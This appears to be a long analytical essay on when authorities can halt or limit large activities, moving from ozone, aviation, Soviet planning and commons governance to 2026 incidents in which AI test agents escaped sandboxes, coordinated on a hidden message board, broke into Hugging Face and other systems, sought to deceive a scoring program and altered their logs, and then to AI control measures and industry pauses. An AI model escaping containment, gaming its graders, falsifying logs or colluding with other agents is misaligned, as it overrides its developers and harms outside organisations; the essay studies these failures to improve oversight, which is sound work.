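Many organisations produced this result by following common rules. The 193 member countries of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, jointly write standards for aircraft, crews and airports. National authorities license the airlines and inspect them. Separate bodies in many countries investigate accidents, so the regulator does not have to judge its own mistakes. Since 1976, American crews have been able to report errors confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually waives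 the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly, so pilots have a reason to report their errors instead of hiding them, as the officers Sagan studied had good reason to do.

Airlines also largely share regulators' interest in safety, because a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens customers away. Supervision is still necessary. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design, and had not understood how strongly new software could push the nose down. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days later than China did.

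Common aviation rules have not made flying equally safe everywhere. In the least safe group of countries, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the safest group. The least safe countries are mostly poorer, so old aircraft and bad runways may explain part of the gap. But government supervision also falls short, with an average score of only 69% in ICAO's audits in 2025. The main weaknesses were in fixing known problems, employing enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airports, which gives governments elsewhere a reason to improve, much as the ozone treaty's trade rules did.

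Accidents are easier to count than most things a regulator cares about, but the count depends on the definition. For 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents, four of them fatal, while the airlines' association, IATA (2026), counted 51, eight of them fatal. Rates also vary from year to year. ICAO's rose from 1.87 accidents per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025), then fell to 2.2. These differences are far too small to explain the fifty-year trend, but nobody can say how much of that trend came from regulation and how much from better engines and navigation.

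### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The FAA also carried out one of the fastest recorded shutdowns of a large system. At 9:42 on the morning of 11 September 2001, its national command centre learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Hijackers had already flown two others into the World Trade Center. Ben Sliney, on his first day as the centre's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. More than 4,500 were in the air, and by 12:16 the sky was clear of commercial and private flights (Dwyre, 2021, *Shutting Down the Sky*).

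One institution gave this order, but some of its control centres had already acted on their own. New York's centre closed its airspace at 9:05, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, and Boston's decided to stop departures at about the same time. Nobody had rehearsed a national shutdown, and AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, describes the command centre's actions as ad hoc.

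The FAA already had a system of control in place on the morning of September 11, 2001. Pilots needed a licence to fly, most were already in radio contact with a controller, and they were used to following instructions. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) gives figures of 17,500 controllers and 460 airports with air traffic control, about one airport for every ten aircraft. Every crew had already planned to land that day, and controllers could ground all the aircraft without knowing which ones were dangerous.

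Sliney's order worked on everyone except the hijackers. They had switched off the transponders, which identify an aircraft to controllers, on three of the four planes. Three planes had already hit their targets when he gave the order, and the fourth crashed about twenty minutes later, after its passengers fought back. The shutdown would have stopped further hijackings only if the attackers had not yet taken control of their planes.

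The halt also depended on Canada, which turned back 270 flights over the Atlantic and took in 224 more, carrying over 33,000 passengers, according to Cader's *Four Days in September*. Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000 people, received 6,656 of the passengers. The FAA began gradually restarting flights two days later, and within two weeks Congress had approved $5 billion in payments to the airlines and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Many people accepted the losses because the danger was obvious and the halt was short.

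### Soviet planning

The Soviet government tried to direct an entire economy. Its planning agency, Gosplan, drew up a balance for each major product that compared the expected supply with what factories, households and the armed forces would need. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) reports that the economy had 12 million identifiable goods, but an annual plan contained fewer than 30,000 balances. Most goods appeared only as part of a total, if at all, so a ministry could meet its target for men's footwear and still leave the country short of work boots.

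Targets also changed what factories made. If planners set the target for plate glass in square metres, factories made the glass too thin. A target set by weight would have been no better, because factories could then have made the glass too thick.

The historian Yoram Gorlizki documents a more extreme case in *Scandal in Riazan* (2013). In 1959, Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party leader in the province of Ryazan, promised to triple its deliveries of meat to the state within a year. That December he reported that he had done so, and he received one of the country's highest honours. But local officials had slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and bought meat from other provinces to pass off as their own. The next year, with far fewer animals left, deliveries collapsed, and Larionov killed himself.

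The central authorities depended on reports from people they rewarded or punished based on those reports. The Hoover Institution describes a factory that claimed to be meeting its plan for more than a year before builders had finished it. Managers also had reason to hold back output. If a manager had a target of 100 and could produce 110, delivering all 110 might raise her target to 110 the following year, so she did better to deliver 101.

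Soviet planning was less centralised than it looked. Markevich and Gregory explain that managers worked mainly to quarterly plans, which ministries and their branches drew up largely out of public view. Temin, in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, notes that planners had no uniform indicators until 1934 and almost half the chairmen of district planning committees at the start of 1937 had been in the job for less than a year. Shortages of ordinary goods continued under later governments that had decades of peace, stable staff and eventually computers, which weakens the argument that the Soviet Union never gave central planning a fair trial.

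The planners could still direct the few things they valued most. In the second half of 1941, they moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of reach of the German army, and they later put the first satellite into orbit. Heavy industry also grew quickly for decades. These efforts had simple goals, and the leadership was willing to let other parts of the economy go short to meet them. It could not run the whole economy this way, because not everything can have priority. This fits Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, although the falsified reports were at least as much a problem of alignment.

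### Schemes that erased local knowledge

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that officials simplify places to make them "legible", meaning easy to count, tax and manage from a distance. One of his examples is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, mostly Norway spruce, which made the timber easy to measure and harvest. The first crop grew very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The second grew less well because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

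Scott also describes Tanzania, whose government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s. Officials wanted to bring schools and clinics to people who lived far apart. The farmers knew which of their old fields flooded and when to plant each one, but much of this knowledge was useless in the new villages. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for this kind of practical skill.

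Scott thinks the worst planning disasters require simplification, great confidence in a scientific design, a government prepared to impose it by force and a population too weak to resist, so his claim is narrower than a general attack on planning. Simplification by itself can be useful, since health workers need maps and lists of households to vaccinate people. Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often such schemes succeed. Smallpox eradication was a standardised scheme run from Geneva, but it relied on villagers to say who was ill, and its staff changed methods they saw failing.

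### Irrigation and fisheries without a central authority

Some groups manage a shared resource well without an outside authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined irrigation in eastern Spain, where farmers near Valencia have shared river water under their own rules for more than 500 years. On many canals, farmers take turns drawing water during dry periods. The next farmer in line is usually waiting nearby and has good reason to notice if someone takes too long. Officials elected by the irrigators hear disputes at a weekly court outside Valencia's cathedral.

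Fishers at Alanya in Turkey worked out a different rotation in the 1970s. Each September they drew lots for named fishing sites. They moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, so everyone got a turn at the best sites. A fisher who tried to use a good site out of turn would meet the person whose day it was. In both places, people monitored each other with almost no extra effort because the rules gave them a reason to be there.

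Ostrom compared successful groups with groups that had failed or were struggling. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, newcomers kept entering the fishery and nobody could agree on limits, so the catch fell. From such comparisons she derived eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs match their benefits.
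3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the group's right to organise itself.
8. In a larger system, small groups operate within bigger ones.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found these principles well supported. It also recommended splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary of the group from the boundary of the resource. The result is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from case studies, and researchers did not assign rules to villages at random. A group that already gets on well may find it easier to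 monitor its members and to protect its fish. The principles also seem better at distinguishing long-lasting institutions from failed ones than at predicting which young ones will do well.

The laboratory experiments on talk and fines reduce the first worry, since strangers also did better when they could discuss the rules. Scale is a harder problem, because Ostrom chose resources that each lay within one country and affected about 50 to 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on them. These people could see one another's behaviour and expected to be neighbours for years.

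Larger systems can combine several authorities. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for American cities in which many independent units of government served the same area. In the 1940s, for example, companies and towns near Los Angeles were pumping too much groundwater, and no single agency took over. The users negotiated limits, a court made them binding, a state official monitored the pumping, and a new water district charged fees to help refill the basin. Each had independent powers, and none could have solved the problem alone.

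### What separates the cases

| Case | Goal | Who had to act | How easy to measure | Alternatives available | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | End use of listed chemicals | 198 parties and their industries | Easy, from air samples | New chemicals | Trade limits and aid | 99% phased out |
| Smallpox | No cases | Hundreds of thousands of health workers | Easy, from the rash | One-dose vaccine | None over governments | Eradicated |
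| Malaria | No cases | Similar | Hard, many without symptoms | Insecticide that lost its effect | None over governments | WHO gave up in 1969 |
| Air safety | Fewer deaths | 193 countries and their airlines | Easy, from crashes | Better equipment and training | Licences and bans | Risk down 39-fold |
| Airspace closure | Land every aircraft | Over 4,500 crews | Easy, mostly from radar | Any nearby airport | Controllers' authority | Clear by 12:16 |
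| Soviet planning | Choose the economy's output | Every factory and farm | Hard, from self-reporting | Few when supplies ran short | Severe | Early growth, lasting shortages |
| Valencia's canals | Share scarce water | Thousands of farmers | Easy, from the canal bank | Little other water | Mostly small fines | Lasted over 500 years |

The number of people involved does not explain the results, since smallpox eradication needed far more people than the meat campaign in Ryazan. Nor does harsh enforcement, since Soviet officials could lose their jobs or, under Stalin, their lives, while the WHO could only ask for cooperation. Severe penalties may even have made matters worse by giving people a stronger reason to falsify the reports that planners depended on.

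Independent measurement better distinguishes the successes from the failures. An air sample can be checked without trusting a chemical company, and a farmer waiting for water can see his neighbour's gate. The successful authorities also set out only to end one activity or limit one harm, and left people free to decide how to refrigerate their food or where to fly. Soviet planners needed to know about millions of goods because they wanted to make the decisions about all of them. Where authorities succeeded, most people also gave up little by complying, or gained from it.

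An authority has some control over these conditions. Governments helped create substitutes for CFCs by threatening to ban the chemicals, and the smallpox campaign got better information by offering rewards. An institution that lacks a good measure or a cheap alternative may be able to develop one, although money and effort do not always produce one, as the malaria campaign showed.

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule. If six features could each be present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and seven cases could cover at most seven of them, so many different rules would fit equally well. The cases are also famous, and people remember the Montreal Protocol partly because so few treaties have done as well. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, combined the results of 82 studies.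 It found that treaties on trade and finance tended to work but most others did not, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help. This corrects the comparison above, in which enforcement looks unimportant. Enforcement may help mainly when the enforcer can tell who is breaking the rules.

The ozone treaty and smallpox eradication still refute the claim that nobody could ever halt or limit a worldwide activity, since a single success is enough to refute it. They don't show how likely the next attempt is to succeed. Comparisons within one institution or one set of rules are more informative about that because they hold more things constant. Another such comparison is between the WHO's campaigns against smallpox and polio. WHO members resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so most cases are invisible,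 and children need several doses of the vaccine. Polio should therefore be harder to eradicate than smallpox, given the conditions above. Cases have fallen by more than 99%, but the campaign missed its deadline by more than two decades.

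## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about developers' control of their own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took nine days to connect its own AI agents with a break-in at another company, although it owned the computers, set the tasks, recorded what the agents did and could switch them off. Those advantages should give a company testing its own AI system a better view of it than health workers had of smallpox.

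AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to have no access to the internet or other agents. But the agents could fetch software from a shared service, and some of them found ways to use that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

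METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

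Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. A task the models had never solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved.

Agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring program, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because the company's version of the test never checked how agents got their answers. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),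 explains this missing check.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys to several internal systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the tests. The agents did much less damage than their access would have allowed because of what they were looking for, and nobody at OpenAI was limiting what they did there.

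### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to flag suspicious activity, and cut off the agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described the attacker as an autonomous AI system whose underlying model Hugging Face could not identify. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

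In late May, about seven weeks before that disclosure, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By then, agents had gained administrator control of the service, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it went down. Security staff then found the intrusion, took the service offline, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

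The rebuild had wiped the message board but did not change the experimental model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet. A later company review of one of the training runs found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Staff had treated the problem as a security breach and fixed the vulnerability, but the model had also learned to look for ways out.

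OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned an attack on its own research systems. Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

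Much of the attack had ended before anyone cut it off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but does not know why. If so, the largest reduction in the attack may have been unintended.

### Other cases in 2026

Outsiders waited longer for information in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The sequence was:

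1. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access.
2. In August, OpenAI became aware of it.
3. On 10 September, OpenAI told the Australian government.

The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. For at least 44 of those days, OpenAI failed to detect what its agents had done. The government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August the company learned of it. During that time, OpenAI had information the government needed to protect its own system, and the government had no way to know it should ask.

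Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's troubles were therefore not the result of one company's habits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

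The table sets out the cases by who noticed and who acted.

| What happened | Who noticed | Delay | Who intervened | Where the control loop failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a message board, 12 May | A team at OpenAI | About two weeks | Nobody | Deciding: the warning did not reach the right people |
| Agents took control of a shared service, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | One day to the alert, nine to the repair | OpenAI, on 5 July | Deciding: staff let the test continue |
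| Testing restarted, 7 July | Nobody at first | Twelve days to the next alert | OpenAI, on 19 July | Intervening: the repair left the model unchanged |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | About two days | Hugging Face, on 13 July | Sensing: OpenAI did not see it |
| Agents gained access to Medicare, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | Six to eleven weeks | Neither OpenAI nor the government at the time | Sensing, then telling the government |
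| Claude models broke into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Up to four months until disclosure | Anthropic | Sensing: tests reached real targets |

OpenAI's main failures came before it tried to stop the tests. It owned the machines, and its responders could begin stopping the tests within hours of deciding to do so in July. They could probably have done the same on 27 June. OpenAI was less like a grid operator in Spain with 24 seconds to act than like FirstEnergy in Ohio, which could have cut off customers in time but did not.

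Shutdowns still took time to complete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent also did not remove what it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found stored keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service.

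### Group behaviour and ordinary faults

Testing one agent thoroughly before running thousands helps a company less if the danger comes from how the agents interact, as in the experiments with groups of language models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues argue that AI systems may be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. They describe three kinds of failure: systems with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, systems with opposing goals may come into conflict, and systems may collude, meaning that they cooperate when people do not want them to. They also warn of emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.

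Most of what happened on the message board was collusion in this sense. Agents divided up the work, assigned each other tasks and developed rules about who could use shared tools. They also sometimes failed to coordinate. For example, one agent kept blocking another's queue with its programs and ignored requests to pause.

Yet much of the incident came from ordinary faults, each with a familiar remedy. OpenAI had given many agents the same login. The shared service did not keep its users apart and had security flaws unknown to its maker. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI had also given agents impossible tasks and let them work for days. The tendency to break out did not depend on the group, since an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to break through to the internet on 8 May, before the first known message on the board.

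The group added scale and persistence. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% soon joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Agents close to the end of their budgets also ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. This behaviour makes sense only in a group, because a lone agent has no use for information it can get only by ending its own run.

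METR thinks that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, but says this is hard to judge without further experiments. It also cannot tell how much coordination helped or distracted the agents. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

Even cooperation among agents may have been partly predictable. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents when they have a tool for it, and it believes the habit spread to settings without the tool. An engineer who knew about that training and that the agents shared a service might have expected them to message each other. An attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to predict, since no agent began with that aim.

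To help separate the two explanations, researchers could run the same model on the same tasks with the agents properly isolated, then again with a message board but without the impossible tasks. If isolated agents attacked outside systems just as often, the group would matter little. METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident, a sensible precaution that left the question open.

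Making each agent safer helps, but where one agent can recruit hundreds, a company also has to stop agents from reaching each other. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, and others joined once one existed, a company would expect about 20 agents to start one. If the company made each agent 100 times less likely to do so, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one would, rising to 86% over ten such tests.

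### Whether the repairs answer the criticism

A defender of OpenAI can read the same reports as evidence that control works. The company was running a test to find dangerous abilities before release. It told the public one day after linking its agents to the break-in, let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and published a long list of its own mistakes. It also told the maker of the shared service about the flaws so that other customers could benefit. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and, because the attack had happened over a weekend, arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

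OpenAI's repairs address most of the steps that failed. It has reduced the routes from its research computers to the internet and put separate barriers around risky agents. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the 27 June decision to let the test continue would have needed much better grounds.

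Pausing within an hour of detection would also have been fast enough in July, because the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on one Hugging Face server to wide control over several groups of servers. But the rule will be burdensome if false alarms are common. If monitors wrongly flag one run in 10,000, a company with a million runs a month will get 100 false alarms a month, and its staff may start to assume that the next alert is false too.

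OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its methods for reviewing old records, so success on this incident is weak evidence that its monitors will catch a different one. The repair of 5 and 6 July had also looked good enough for testing to resume. In a fairer trial, outsiders would stage a new kind of escape without telling the monitoring team what to expect.

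In simulated tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version has safeguards, so the figures do not predict how often customers would see such attacks, but they suggest that a newer model may be harder to control with fixes designed for its predecessor.

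### What outsiders could check

METR's investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI responded well. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the questions, which did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. It could also remove confidential details before publication, although METR judged that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Most of what the public knows about the decisions of late May and 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent unflattering facts.

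METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model was running about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught several mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered the log to show a different command from the one they had run. The alterations METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scoring program, not people. Soviet planners had a similar difficulty when they judged factories by the factories' own reports. A company can solve part of the problem by keeping its logs where agents cannot reach them, but it must still make sure that the entries are true.

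No agent reported the others, though METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six that considered alerting a person. At least one declined to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious, but it told nobody. Some agents wrote that they had no way to contact anyone outside, so developers could try giving them a reporting channel like the one pilots have.

METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, called for investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has in US air crash investigations. The law would require this access if companies did not agree to it. An investigator with that access could have examined the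 decision of 27 June without asking OpenAI to include it.

Even a powerful investigator can start only from incidents that someone has noticed. The cases here came to light because a victim spotted an intruder, a service broke down or a company reviewed its records. Nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed, so a rise in reported incidents may mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder.

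Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents they have missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one monitor finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first one's incidents, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, which leaves about 10 that neither monitor found. But the method assumes that an incident hidden from one monitor is no harder than average for the other to find. If both monitors read the same logs, and agents have altered those logs, the true number will be higher than the estimate.

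## Who has been able to slow, limit or stop AI development

A developer can stop training a more capable model without knowing how many incidents its monitors have missed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. They did not all mean the same thing by slowing. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that pacing does "not mean 'stopping'".

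A company that thinks its industry is moving too fast but doesn't slow down usually cites competition. It argues that if it slowed down alone, a rival would take its customers and its lead, and the same technology would arrive almost as soon from someone who may be less careful.

### The race as a game

This argument fits in a small table from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Developers A and B each choose to slow down or continue. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

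| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

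Suppose an authority takes *p* from any developer that continues. A developer that continues then gets 4 − *p* if its rival slows and 1 − *p* if it doesn't, while one that slows still gets 3 or 0. If *p* is more than 1, slowing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore slow, neither is penalized, and each gets 3 instead of 1. This means a company can, without contradicting itself, ask for such a law and keep racing until it passes.

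Developers respond to the penalty they expect, so if the authority catches only one in four developers that continue, the fine has to be more than 4. The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If A alone faces a penalty of 2, A slows and gets 0 while B continues and gets 4. American opponents of regulation have this outcome in mind when they bring up China.

Real companies make this choice repeatedly, so they may be able to cooperate without any authority. Suppose each developer slows as long as the other has always slowed, and otherwise continues permanently. A developer that breaks the arrangement gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. Keeping to the arrangement is the better choice if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one in three. The pricing agents that kept prices high to avoid a price war were in a similar position.

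This solution requires that each developer can see what the others are doing and that there are later rounds. Amodei's main worry in September was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. If that gives one company a permanent lead, its rivals will have no chance to punish it for breaking an agreement.

The numbers in the table are invented, and the argument depends most on the 0 for slowing alone. If a company that pauses briefly keeps most of its customers, its payoff might be 2 instead. It would then do better to slow when its rival continues, because it would get 2 rather than 1, but it would still do better to continue when its rival slows. In this version, one developer slows and the other continues. A voluntary pause by one company would be evidence against the original game, but it would not show that the industry can restrain itself.

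### What companies did alone

In February 2026, Anthropic behaved as the original game predicts and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

From August, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped parts of their work without waiting for a rival to do the same or a law to require it. The table sorts these steps and the main government steps of 2026 by degree of control.

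| When | Who acted | What they did | Degree of control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Suspended access to Anthropic's newest models | Halting | Weeks |
| From 2 August | European Commission | Could enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Bounding | No end date |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models | Halting | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
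| August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments | Halting | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Halting | No end date announced with the pause |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Signed a voluntary accord | Bounding | As long as the companies choose |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model | Halting | At least six weeks |
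| By November | Anthropic | Kept each new frontier model out of research on its successors | Bounding | 14 days per model |

No company or government in the table chose what the industry as a whole would build. A company can direct its own staff, as OpenAI did when it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

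The August pauses, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, came soon after both companies had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may be true, but a carmaker that stops a production line to fix faulty brakes also loses money, and it does so to avoid losing more. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company will give up an advantage for everyone's benefit.

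Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. The company moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve the next model's security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is still not satisfied, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

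Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, eleven days after its initial public offering raised $81 billion. One day's price proves little, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a payoff of 0 for slowing alone.

Other companies continued developing AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of its AI laboratory had supported Amodei in September. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. This looks more like the second version of the game than the first, with companies pausing briefly at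 different times while development continues across the industry.

Amodei has a more optimistic theory, which he calls the race to the top. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing people. In the game's terms, this raises the payoff for slowing alone. The theory has some support. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. But that promise is a much smaller sacrifice than a six-week delay. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given its evaluators all the access it promised, partly because it has trade secrets to protect. He also points out that Anthropic has to stay near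 the front to have this influence, which pushes its competitors to go faster.

Employees could also slow a company, since it cannot train models without engineers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. An engineer who resigns alone faces the same problem as a company that slows alone, because someone else can take their place. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, his warnings had far more effect than his absence could have had. One of his posts drew over 172 million views, and Amodei published his essay a few days later.

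These pauses all shared a weakness, because the company that imposed each one could also end it. Anthropic had already withdrawn one pledge in February when it thought keeping that pledge would put it at a disadvantage. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely entirely on self-regulation by large technology companies.

### What governments did

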